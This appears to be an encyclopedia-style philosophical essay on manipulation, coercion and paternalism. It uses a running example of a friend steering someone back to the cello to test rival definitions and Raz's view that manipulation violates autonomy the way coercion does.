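# Manipulating people toward genuinely valuable ends

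## What are manipulation, coercion and paternalism?

Manipulation is influence on a person's choices or attitudes through trickery, pressure or other means that undermine good reasoning, and it is distinct from both rational persuasion and coercion. Swindlers and seducers are familiar examples of people who manipulate for their own gain, but parents, doctors, friends and governments also manipulate people for those people's own benefit, for example to get them to take their medicine, finish a degree or stay away from a violent partner. Philosophers call this benevolent or paternalistic manipulation, and they disagree about how far the benefit excuses it.

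The philosophical study of manipulation is fairly young. According to Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), philosophers long mentioned manipulation mainly as one of the things that can spoil a person's consent, and one of the earliest sustained discussions came out of medical ethics in 1986. Advertising, political campaigning, online platforms and artificial intelligence have since widened interest in it.

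### Persuading, threatening, manipulating

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons one believes are good and letting them assess those reasons. Coercion means getting people to act by threats that make their other options unacceptable, as in the robber's "your money or your life". Many writers also count physical force, such as locking someone up, as coercion. Sunstein observes in *Manipulation* that coercion typically depends on transparency, since a robber's threat won't work if the victim doesn't notice the gun.

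Manipulation includes several everyday tactics. A guilt trip makes someone feel worse about her plans than the facts warrant. In Sunstein's example, a father who wants his grown child to visit him in a remote part of California brings up the years he spent raising the child, how little fun it sometimes was, and the chance that he will die soon. Flattery makes the target like the flatterer and may make her more receptive to whatever he proposes next. Exaggeration overstates the merits of one choice or the drawbacks of another. Misdirection can work without false statements. Sunstein describes a property company that draws prospective tenants' attention to the monthly price and away from the very high costs of electricity, water and repairs.

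Bioethicists have largely defined manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. Blumenthal-Barby (2012) objects in *Between Reason and Coercion* that this definition is far too broad. It includes a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who compliments his wife to cheer her up after a hard day, though most people would call neither of them a manipulator. The definition therefore needs a further requirement of trickery, pressure or hostility to good reasoning, and philosophers still dispute how to state that requirement precisely.

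### Dana and Theo

Suppose that Dana played the cello for years and has given it up. Her friend Theo believes that playing again would enrich her life, and he is right. He might do any of the following:

- (a) He gives her his reasons for thinking she should take it up again.
- (b) He tells her, falsely, that her old teacher is dying and longs to hear her play.
- (c) He stokes guilt she does not deserve, telling her that she has thrown her parents' sacrifices back in their faces.
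- (d) He signs her up for lessons that she can cancel at no cost.
- (e) He threatens to end the friendship unless she plays.

Variant (a) is rational persuasion, provided Theo believes his own reasons and lets Dana weigh them. Variant (b) is trickery. Theo steers Dana's choice by giving her a false belief, which is enough to make him a manipulator, although Sunstein and some others classify lies separately.

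In (c) it matters that Dana does not deserve the guilt. If she had promised to play at her sister's wedding, Theo could make her feel guilty just by reminding her of a reason she really has. Noggle similarly allows, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative when what she prefers to do is seriously immoral.

Variant (d) is harder to classify. Theo tells no lies and Dana keeps all her options, but he is counting on inertia, people's tendency to stay with whatever arrangement they are in. Inertia is why more employees save for retirement when their employers enrol them automatically. This kind of default is a "nudge", a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing any option or making it burdensome. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, thinks that calling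 opt-out arrangements manipulative would stretch the word until it is useless, but other philosophers are less sure.

Variant (e) is a borderline case between manipulation and coercion. Noggle lists threatening to withdraw a friendship, commonly called emotional blackmail, among ordinary manipulative tactics, but threats are also a means of coercion. Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if she does not comply, and whether Dana would be worse off depends on the point of comparison. The friendship would normally have continued, so compared with the normal course of events, Theo is threatening her. Compared with what he owes her, this is less clear, since nobody has a duty to stay friends forever. Theorists who hold that only illegitimate threats coerce might therefore conclude that he does not coerce her. But some of them would add that a person can coerce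 by threatening to do something he has every right to do unless an improper demand is met, as blackmailers do.

If coercion depends on whether the alternative is unacceptable, then whether Theo is coercing Dana depends on her circumstances. If she has a dozen other friends, she can ignore him, and he has only put pressure on her. But if he is the only person she can talk to, losing him may be more than anyone could reasonably ask her to accept, in which case the same words are coercive.

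### Whose end is it?

Theo's purpose can be valuable in different ways, which affect what he could say in his own defence. If Dana has been saying for a year that she will play again but keeps putting it off, Theo is serving an end she already has, and he can remind her that she said so. Dworkin calls someone a "weak paternalist" if they would interfere only with people's mistakes about how to reach their own ends, for instance by making a driver wear a seatbelt when the driver cares more about safety than convenience.

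Or Dana may be content without music. Theo is then pursuing something good for her that she does not seek, and he cannot point to any stated wish of hers. A "strong paternalist" would interfere even in this case, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers to feel the wind in his hair.

Or the local youth orchestra may need a cellist. The good then belongs to other people, whether or not Dana's own life goes better. Dworkin's example of influence with this kind of aim is a charity that displays pictures of starving infants to raise donations. Theo would need a different defence, based on what Dana might fairly give up for the orchestra.

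It is not always obvious which ends a person already has. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* describes Mr. R., who asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator a few days after a riding accident paralyses him from the neck down. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. A doctor who refuses his request could claim to be defending Mr. R.'s own long-held values. Ben-Moshe argues that this kind of interference is easier to justify than that of a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness, against her stated refusal, because society at large thinks her religion mistaken.

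That seems right as far as it goes, but Ben-Moshe extends the idea to an "ideal self", meaning what a person would value if she had more imagination or more coherent views. There is less evidence of what that self would value. We know what Mr. R. once told his wife, but Theo is largely guessing at what Dana would value after more reflection, and a meddling friend can nearly always persuade himself that deep down she wants what he wants for her.

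### Good for her, whether or not she wants it

Some philosophers hold a simple desire theory of well-being, on which a person's life goes better only when she gets what she actually wants. They would deny that playing the cello could benefit Dana if she has no wish to play. If she is content without the cello, Theo can be right about her only if there are objective goods, which make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and playing the cello well could plausibly supply several of these. Fletcher notes that hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for people, also treats something as good for a person whether or not she wants it. It implies that pleasure benefits even an ascetic who is trying to avoid it.

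Critics call such lists elitist. Roger Crisp mentions a compromise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, which is that the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Theo would then be right only if Dana came to enjoy playing or to want it.

Even if someone is right about what is good for another person, on whichever theory of well-being, it does not follow that he may act on it. Fletcher notes in a footnote that something can be good for a person without others being allowed to foist it on her regardless of her attitudes. As Crisp says, someone can consistently hold a highly élitist view of the good life and support a strict ban on paternalism.

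In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), David Estlund grants for the sake of argument that economists know best, but still opposes giving them extra votes: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Some further principle has to connect knowing best with being in charge. The obvious candidate is that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, but that principle would have given Catholics the right to rule if Catholicism were true. Theo is not passing laws, and friends may do things for each other that economists may not do to voters, but he too needs a further principle.

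van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, discusses a case closer to Theo's, which comes from the philosophers Jonathan Quong and David Enoch. A man asks a friend for a loan, and the friend is sure, probably correctly, that he will spend it on something bad for him, such as drugs. There is nothing wrong with believing that. The wrong, Enoch suggests, lies in refusing the loan for that reason, because the borrower's authority over his own life rules his welfare out as a ground for the friend's decision. Van Oosterum agrees about the belief but not about the ruling out: he thinks the man's welfare remains a reason, to be weighed against his autonomy. Much hangs on this disagreement, because if Enoch is right the value of the cello may not even get onto Theo's scales.

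None of this means Theo should mind his own business. John Stuart Mill is the best-known opponent of interfering with adults for their own good, yet he insists in *On Liberty* that people should do more to help each other. He adds that benevolence has better instruments than "whips and scourges", and variant (a) is one of them.

### Paternalism without force

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices, without their agreement, for their own good. Dworkin's fuller analysis has three conditions: the act or omission interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the paternalist acts only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

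Seatbelt laws are paternalistic, but so are many acts that involve no force. Dworkin's examples include doctors who keep a diagnosis from a patient and a teacher who is less than honest with a student about the student's lack of philosophical ability. Sunstein recounts that when tests showed his father had an untreatable brain tumour and about a year to live, his mother told his father that the doctors had found nothing serious. Sunstein writes that he does not know whether she was wrong to do it.

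By these conditions, Theo is a paternalist when he lies about the teacher or plays on Dana's guilt, as long as he does it for her sake. If he mainly wants someone to play duets with, he is a manipulator but not a paternalist. The cancellable lessons are again a doubtful case, this time because it is unclear whether they interfere with her liberty or autonomy.

Small cases like Theo's are common between people who are close. Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* gives the examples of a friend who hides another's cigarettes and a woman who does not tell her roommate that the roommate's abusive ex-boyfriend came by. Tsai thinks people object to such treatment because it shows distrust in their ability to look after themselves and intrudes on matters that are theirs to decide. The distrust hurts more coming from a friend than from a government, since the friend has singled out one person.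 But Tsai also argues that an act that would be wrong from a stranger can be acceptable from a friend, because friends know each other well and share a history.

Even giving reasons can be paternalistic. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that this happens when the speaker offers reasons out of distrust in the other person's judgement, lets that distrust show, and intrudes on a decision that is hers. If Theo sends Dana a fourth article about music and the ageing brain, he may well be acting paternalistically. Paternalism and manipulation therefore overlap, but each can occur without the other. Theo can be paternalistic while arguing honestly, and if he lies to Dana for the sake of the youth orchestra, he manipulates her without being paternalistic.

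### How wrong, and why?

If manipulation is absolutely wrong, nobody may ever do it, whatever the consequences. If it is pro tanto wrong, there is always a reason against it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. If it is presumptively wrong, one should assume it is wrong unless something about the situation cancels that assumption, in which case there may be nothing against it at all.

Noggle separates these views with the case of an interrogator who could manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few philosophers would forbid this, so few hold the absolute view. The other two views differ over what the interrogator should do if an honest method would work equally well. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, he should prefer the honest method. If the emergency has cancelled the presumption against manipulation, he has no moral reason to prefer either.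 The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two views. On a combined view, there is nothing to regret when Theo bluffs Dana at poker, but there is when he lies to her about her teacher, even if she gets thirty good years of music out of it, because he could have tried harder to persuade her honestly.

Two questions about Theo therefore need separate answers. The first is what counts as manipulation, and so which variants of his case involve it. The second is when and why manipulation is wrong, given that Theo is right about the cello in every variant. The answer to one limits the answer to the other. For example, anyone who thinks that all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation, and that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that Theo may only use rational persuasion.

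## Is it still manipulation when the end is good?

Theo can admit that he manipulated Dana and cite the thirty good years of music as justification, or he can deny that he manipulated her at all, because he did it for her. The denial has some appeal. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a doctor treating a severely depressed patient. The patient has settled views that bear on her treatment, but depression makes it hard for her to act on them, so the doctor phrases the odds in whichever way will lead her to the choice those views support. Gorin expects some readers to object that this can't be manipulation, since the doctor has done nothing wrong. He agrees that she has done nothing wrong, all things considered, but still thinks she manipulates her patient.

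The objection treats manipulation as wrong by definition. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, an act made right by a good end would not be manipulation, and it would make no sense to ask whether a good end excuses manipulation. Most philosophers avoid such definitions. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks moral argument goes better when words like "manipulation" refer to facts about an act, which we can then give as reasons for condemning or approving of it. If manipulation is defined this way, a good end can stop an act from being manipulation only if the definition refers to the act's end.

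### Going round a person's reason

Manipulation is often thought to bypass the target's reason. Strictly understood, this means that the influence produces behaviour with no input from the target's deliberation, whatever end it serves. The stock examples are hypnosis, behavioural conditioning and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, though their real power is probably much smaller. Gorin borrows another example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth's dean wishes she worked harder, so he hires psychologists who brainwash her into becoming a highly motivated and productive scholar. Achievement is on Fletcher's list of objective goods, and Beth now has plenty of it, but nobody would hesitate on that account to say that the dean manipulated her.

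The strict definition also leaves out most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. When Theo stokes Dana's guilt, she can notice what he is doing, think it over and then give in. His lie relies even more on her reason, since she believes that her old teacher is dying and sensibly concludes that she had better play soon. Thought plays the smallest part in (d), where Theo counts on Dana not getting round to cancelling her lessons, so the definition comes closest to covering the mildest thing he might do. Some writers require only that the influence be hidden from the target, but guilt trips and nagging are usually done openly.

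A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation. That includes guilt trips, but also many influences that don't seem manipulative. Blumenthal-Barby's counterexample is the graphic health warning, which may frighten smokers without telling them anything new. Another, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is dressing up for a job interview. The applicant wears a smart suit to make an impression, even though it is poor evidence of what he is like the rest of the year, but it would be strange to call him a manipulator.

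The health warning seems not to count as manipulation because fear of smoking fits the facts about smoking, rather than because the warning's purpose is good. The interview also suggests that the purpose need not be good, since the applicant wants a salary and isn't acting for the interviewer's benefit. Or suppose a company selling nicotine patches prints the health ministry's photograph of a diseased lung purely for profit. Its motive is worse than the ministry's, but its advertisement is hardly more manipulative, seemingly because it appeals to the same well-founded fear.

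A defender of the looser definition could therefore widen "reason" to include emotions that fit the facts. This is sensible, but we would still need to know which appeals to emotion are fitting and which are manipulative, and that is nearly the question we started with.

### Good reasons used as levers

Gorin concludes, more radically, that a manipulator can leave the target's reason unimpaired. In one of his cases, a US presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God and Scripture needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he regularly quotes the Bible in public while arguing for his platform. His audience infers that he is like them, and some vote for him because of it. He does not bypass their reason, since the quotations work only on people who can draw that inference.

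A natural reply is that he has misused the voters' reason even if he has not avoided it. Perhaps manipulation either bypasses reason or subverts it by keeping it from doing its job. Suppose that job is to help people pursue their own ends. Gorin describes a ninety-year-old woman, with six months to live at most, who insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks futile and has already decided not to give her. To avoid hurting her, he gets her to turn it down herself by telling her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, when he could have told her that 90 per cent do. She wants every chance of a longer life, so the wording has defeated her purpose.

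The depressed patient's doctor exploits the same quirk, which psychologists call the framing effect, with the opposite result. Her choice of words does roughly what the patient's own reason would have done if the patient were well. If manipulation had to subvert reason in this sense, the doctor would not be a manipulator, because the end she serves is the patient's own. Gorin takes the case to show that the definition is wrong, but someone who already doubts that the doctor is manipulating anybody could take it to show that the definition is right.

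Suppose that the job of reason is to guide people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they happen to want. Benevolently steering them there would then seem not to be manipulation, but Gorin offers two cases against this. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time, and gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until you trust him. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She knows that she cannot win on that issue, so she adopts the most popular position on everything else and argues for it persuasively. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones. Green's supporters therefore vote as they have good reason to vote, and for those reasons, but he thinks that she still manipulates them.

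Green is a weaker example than she seems, because she hides a fact her voters would surely want to know, which is that the whole point of her campaign is to enact climate policies most of them oppose. The case of the man who cultivates your trust is harder to explain away. Each piece of his advice is good, and you are right to follow it, but if you found his journal a year later, you would feel, with some justification, that he had been manipulating you the whole time.

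In a 2018 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day without tracking it, because its hands would be in the same place whatever the hour. Theo's lie about the teacher similarly fails to track Dana's reasons. She does have reason to return to the cello, but the lie would have sent her back just as surely if she had damaged tendons and playing would cripple her.

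This definition has a loophole. Theo lied because he had good grounds for thinking that music would enrich Dana's life, and he would have kept quiet if he had known she had damaged tendons. If his judgement counts as part of the process, then the process tracks her reasons rather well, possibly better than she does. Anyone who defends this definition therefore has to say where the influence begins. It plausibly begins with what Theo does to Dana, because otherwise a kind and well-informed liar could never manipulate anyone. Massimo Renzo's version closes the loophole explicitly by including cases in which people do what they have reason to do but for the wrong reason.

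It is harder to say which reasons an influence has to track. Once Dana believes the lie, she thinks she has a strong reason to play for her teacher, but that reason doesn't exist. Her real reason to play, that it would make her life better, may be one she doesn't accept. Philosophers also separate moral reasons from prudential ones, and the two might conflict for Dana if the youth orchestra needs a cellist.

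### Leading people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that manipulators lead people astray. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate to the situation and make things stand out in proportion to their relevance. Acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

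Manipulation covers far more than lying. Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful largely by insinuation and by drawing his attention to things like a misplaced handkerchief. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and when Gretel's turn comes, Hansel sulks. She already knows he prefers Chinese food, but he wants her sympathy to give his preference more weight than it deserves that evening.

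For Noggle, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which it is meant to move someone, not on the technique. A psychologist who conditions a patient to want what she already thinks she should want is practising therapy. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight, is engaged in what he calls "non-rational counselling". On this account, a good aim can keep an influence from being manipulation, but the aim must be to put the person's beliefs, desires or feelings in better order; aiming to improve her life is not enough. Theo wants more music in Dana's life, and he tries to achieve this by giving her a false belief in (b) and unfitting guilt in (c).

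Gorin objects in a note that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulators, who steer people towards behaviour they themselves think is well supported by reasons. Noggle's account can include them, though, because his ideals are standards for states of mind. A person can fall short of those ideals and still act with good reason, as when a false belief leads to a wise decision. Noggle also discusses, in a note, leading someone into a worse state as a step towards a better one. He counts this as manipulation, and so as degrading to its target, but allows that it may sometimes be permissible.

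Claudia Mills similarly argues that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. In a passage that Noggle quotes in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), she writes that the manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Gorin replies that a good reason can be just as effective a lever. That is true of the man who cultivates your trust, but Mills's description fits Theo's lie very well. He could give Dana a good reason, that playing would enrich her life, but he gives her one he knows is worthless because it will work better. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a condition that rules this out, which is that the reasons a speaker gives must be the ones that persuade him. Theo's good end makes his failure to meet this condition plainer, because that end is the reason he should have given her.

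Philosophers who accept the trickery account still disagree about who sets the standard. Noggle thinks it is set by the influencer's own view of the ideal settings. He compares this to lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what he says, not on whether it is true. This standard is also practical, because Theo can tell what he thinks Dana ought to feel, and a rule against manipulation is little use to people who cannot tell when they are breaking it. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which depends on whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. Anne Barnhill suspects that we ordinarily use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

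Suppose Theo grew up believing that children owe their parents something in return for every sacrifice, and sincerely thinks Dana should be ashamed. By Noggle's standard he is not manipulating her in (c), just as someone who sincerely says the earth is flat is not lying. By Hanna's standard he is, because Dana's guilt is undeserved. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating people either, and says we should criticise him for his racism. He adds that sincere advice can still be pushy or cruel. Even so, his standard is lenient toward people who manipulate out of kindness, because someone who badly wants a friend to do the right thing will find it easy to believe that her guilt is deserved or that the danger is as great as he says. A good end is not part of Noggle's definition, but it can help make someone sincere, and so not manipulative by that definition.

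Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that benevolent nudges can be manipulative without any trickery. His example is a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will eat more of the healthy things. The manager does not aim to give them a faulty belief or desire, and if they choose irrationally, he accepts that as a side effect. Klenk counts him as a manipulator and traces manipulation in general to carelessness about whether an influence reveals reasons to its target. The example is not decisive. In (b), Theo intends the false belief as firmly as he intends the music, because the belief is his means. It is not clear that the cafeteria case involves any fault for the manager to intend, since health is relevant to lunch, and a pupil who notices the salad first may be paying more attention to what matters than she otherwise would.

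### Does it have to be bad for the target?

Unlike these definitions, Barnhill's takes into account whether the target is better or worse off. She agrees that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, but adds that it does so in ways that are typically against their self-interest, or likely to be in the particular case. Under this definition, Theo might hope that the value of the cello will count in his favour.

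Theo cannot avoid the charge of manipulation just by showing that Dana gained, because the definition's conditions are joined by "or". He would also have to show that misleading people as he did is usually harmless. False beliefs about the health of people we love typically do us no good, and neither does undeserved guilt, so (b) and (c) still fit the definition even if things turn out well.

Influencing people toward a good end may sometimes still be manipulation. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan discusses Tom Sawyer, who feigns enthusiasm for a chore so that his friends will want to do it. They pick up the feeling from him without treating his opinion as a reason. She then turns to less self-interested manipulators, whose targets do not yet share the end but would if they understood more of the situation. A teacher who fakes a passion for Latin verbs could be one of these. Pupils who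 become more enthusiastic than the subject warrants are usually better off for it, so the teacher does not manipulate them on Barnhill's definition, but Greenspan would say that the teacher does.

A further difficulty is that we can describe a "way" of misleading someone broadly or narrowly. We could say that Theo gives Dana a false belief, that he gives her a false belief about a dying friend, or that he gives her a false belief that comes from someone who knows her well and gets her back to something she loved. Beliefs of the first two sorts typically harm people, but those of the third might typically help. Barnhill's wording does not settle which description to use. If we use the narrowest, we need only ask whether this act is likely to be bad for this person, and someone who reliably benefits people could then deceive them routinely without manipulating anyone.

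In ordinary speech, manipulation can have a good end. We can say without contradiction that a woman manipulated her husband into giving up cigarettes and that this added ten years to his life. A lie can also have a good end. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, gives the example of police officers who tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although they know that his death was painful. They may well be right to tell her this, but it is still a lie, and it is hard to see why manipulation should be different.

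Theo might try another clause of Robert Goodin's definition. Goodin holds that manipulation is deceptive and goes against the target's "putative will", meaning what she would have chosen without the interference. If Dana has been promising for a year to play again, a lie that gets her to do it may seem to accord with her will. But without the lie she would have put it off again, and the lie overrides that choice.

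A weaker version of Barnhill's idea is more promising. Shlomo Cohen, who thinks manipulation has no strict definition, lists unwanted effects on the target among several features that make an influence a clearer example of it. On this view, Dana's delight at playing again could make Theo's lie a somewhat less clear example, though he would still have covertly influenced her thinking.

### Nagging and weakness of will

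Plenty of manipulation involves no trickery. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides nothing, and they need not believe anything false. In one of Klenk's cases, a terrible cook called Mark tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. She may be right to believe him and to be frightened, in which case he hasn't moved her beliefs or emotions away from the ideal.

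For this reason some philosophers describe manipulation, or one form of it, as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King took this view in the 1986 discussion from medical ethics, and their leading example is benevolent. A doctor makes it clear to a patient that he will be upset if she does not take a drug. She gives in, still unconvinced, for the sake of a better relationship with him. They call this manipulation even though the drug is medically necessary.

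Manipulation cannot consist only of pressure, because many tricks involve none. Defining it as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why one word covers two such different things. In a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Noggle tries to explain this with what he calls the Mistake Account. Manipulation, he now says, works by getting people to make a mistake. Tricks produce a faulty state of mind, while pressure produces akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. The teenager's parents, for example, act against their better judgement when they buy him a phone after his fortieth request, even though they think it would be bad for him.

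Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, and supporting cases are easy to find, because giving in is often sensible. Carola may judge that eating a bad lunch is worth it to keep Mark from hurting himself, in which case she eats it in line with her better judgement. The parents may decide that a month of peace is worth the price of a phone. If Carola and the parents make no mistake, the Mistake Account implies that nobody has manipulated them. One could reply that Mark's threat is really coercion, but that doesn't help much with the teenager's case.

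If a man knows he should see a dentist but keeps not going until his sister nags him into it, she has helped him overcome weakness of will. On the Mistake Account she has therefore not manipulated him, which sounds right. But if he has foolishly concluded that his teeth are fine, and she wears him down until he goes anyway, he acts against his own judgement and she has manipulated him. The visit is equally valuable to him in both cases, so on this account the difference is whether he already accepts the end.

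### Telling only the helpful truths

Theo could also give up lies, guilt and nagging, and simply be choosy about the truth. Suppose he shows Dana two studies that found benefits from playing music in later life. He keeps back a third, which found none, because he thinks it badly designed and fears that it would put her off. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. It has five conditions:

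- The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of something.
- He believes that it is true and rationally justified.
- He knows of some accurate information that she might take as important evidence against it.
- He deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead her.
- She has no compelling reason to expect him to leave it out.

These conditions exclude a lot of ordinary selectiveness, such as running out of time, putting the best points first, or skipping what the listener already knows. Burying an awkward fact in small print does meet them. Politicians and salespeople have a good deal of licence to be selective because everyone expects them to argue for one side, but friends have less. Breakey remarks that if you need a car, you might expect frankness from your best friend even if she sells cars. Dana would presumably expect it from Theo, so he can manipulate her with two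 studies that a music shop could innocently give her.

Whether this is manipulation is open to dispute. Breakey appeals partly to a dictionary sense of "manipulate", to manage or use skilfully, but by that definition every good teacher is a manipulator. By Noggle's 1996 standard, Theo probably isn't manipulating Dana, because he thinks the third study is a red herring, and the ideal for beliefs requires keeping someone's attention on what is true and relevant. By Hanna's standard, the answer depends on whether the study really was poor. If manipulation is a failure to track reasons, what Theo does is more likely to count as manipulation, because Dana's opinion cannot respond to a study she has never heard of and would be the same even if that study were excellent.

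Breakey has a better argument than one based on the dictionary. In it, the speaker works out in advance how the listener would reason, then arranges what she knows so that she reaches the conclusion he wants without noticing what he has done. This fairly describes what Theo does, even when his conclusion is true and his evidence is sound. If the third study is as bad as he thinks, he could have shown it to Dana and told her what was wrong with it.

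### Theo's variants compared

The table applies each definition to variants (b), (c) and (d), assuming Theo knows that Dana's guilt is undeserved. The last column shows whether it makes a difference that playing the cello is good for her.

| Definition of manipulation | (b) Lie about the teacher | (c) Undeserved guilt | (d) Cancellable lessons | Does the benefit matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strict | No | No | Arguably | No |
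| Any non-rational influence | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failing to track reasons | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if Theo's own judgement is part of the process |
| Trickery, influencer's standard | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Trickery, objective standard | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Trickery against self-interest (Barnhill) | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Only if that way of misleading people is usually harmless |
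| Non-coercive pressure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mistake Account | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if she thinks she should cancel and never does | No |

So Theo can't plausibly deny that he manipulated Dana in (b) or (c). At most, the music could excuse the manipulation.

The lessons are different because Theo has not given Dana a false belief or a misplaced feeling, and he has put hardly any pressure on her, though inertia would keep her enrolled in a bad course as easily as in a good one. Defenders of nudges often add that some arrangement is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good answer. A passenger on a packed train cannot help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The defence does not apply to Theo anyway, because Dana was not enrolled in anything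 until he enrolled her. It would be better if he told her straight away that he had booked the lessons and how to cancel them, which would make (d) little more than a pushy invitation.

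## Does manipulation violate autonomy as much as coercion does?

Theo can still argue that he lied to Dana about her teacher but never threatened her, and many people would call a kind lie milder than a kind threat. Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arranges ways of getting people to act along a spectrum of force, running from compulsion through coercion and then manipulation towards persuasion and simple requests. It is easy to read this as a moral scale too, on which replacing threats with tricks is an improvement.

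The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz disagreed. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he treats coercion and manipulation as violations of the same condition of autonomy, and he thinks both must meet the same conditions to be justified. His view is especially relevant to Theo because Raz believes that some ways of life are objectively better than others. As a perfectionist, he thinks governments may promote valuable ways of life, so he would not object to Theo by arguing that nobody can know what is good for Dana.

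### What an autonomous life requires

Raz pictures an autonomous person as the author of her own life, but only in part, because much of anyone's life is outside their control. He values a life that someone has actually shaped through her own decisions, and he values the capacity to live that way because of what people do with it. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, lists three conditions for that capacity: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

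The mental abilities are fairly ordinary, such as reasoning, planning and knowing something about oneself. Raz says more about options. His Man in the Pit has enough food and water to survive but can make only trivial decisions. His Hounded Woman shares an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so she can think only about staying alive. Neither is autonomous. Having many options is also not enough if all but one would probably end a person's existing way of life. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, the pianist lacks an adequate choice, even if he could later live well without the piano.

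Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation by other people. Raz says that it cannot be reduced to the other conditions of autonomy, and that it designates "one of the proper relations between people". Wall's *Autonomy and Options* helps to explain why abilities alone are not enough. It describes a man with exemplary psychological capacities who lives in surroundings where someone else steers how he uses them. Even if we add that he has plenty of options, he is not leading his life on his own terms.

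Coercion violates a person's independence by reducing their options, whereas manipulation leaves the options unchanged but, in Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". When Theo threatens to end the friendship unless Dana plays, she can no longer keep both her friend and her free evenings. When he tells her that her teacher is dying, she can still do everything she could before, but he has corrupted the way she decides.

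This contrast is slightly too simple. The lie changes the options Dana thinks she has, since she now believes she could comfort a dying woman. Wall argues that how options look to a person matters to her autonomy, as well as what they are really worth. Some pressure also changes real options, as when the nagged parents can no longer both refuse the phone and have a quiet evening. Undeserved guilt fits Raz's description better than the lie or the nagging does. These cases don't defeat his argument, though, because it requires only that coercion and manipulation both subject one person's will to another's.

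That claim explains why intentions matter to him. Two people can face the same choices, one because somebody deliberately interfered and the other because of the weather. As Burra reads Raz, deliberate interference always invades autonomy, while the weather does not necessarily do so. Coercion can also be an insult, even over something trivial, because people have come to treat making one's own choices as a sign of being an autonomous person. This extends easily to manipulation. If Dana found out about the lie, she would probably feel insulted before she had worked out whether it had left her worse off.

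### From the same condition to the same justification

Raz's reasoning can be reconstructed in six steps:

1. A person has the conditions for an autonomous life only if her choices are independent, which means free from coercion and manipulation by others.
2. Coercing her violates her independence because it subjects her will to someone else's, even if it costs her no option worth having.
3. Manipulating her also subjects her will to someone else's, by corrupting the way she decides.
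4. So manipulating her violates her independence, even if she keeps all her options and mental abilities.
5. Coercion needs special justification because it violates independence.
6. So manipulation needs special justification of the same kind.

Step 5 overlooks that a serious threat, besides violating a person's independence, can leave her with no real choice except to protect the life she has. Manipulation seldom does that. A critic could therefore accept every step and still say that coercion usually needs a stronger justification, since there is more to justify. The argument supports requiring the same kind of justification for both, but it doesn't establish how much a particular lie or threat needs.

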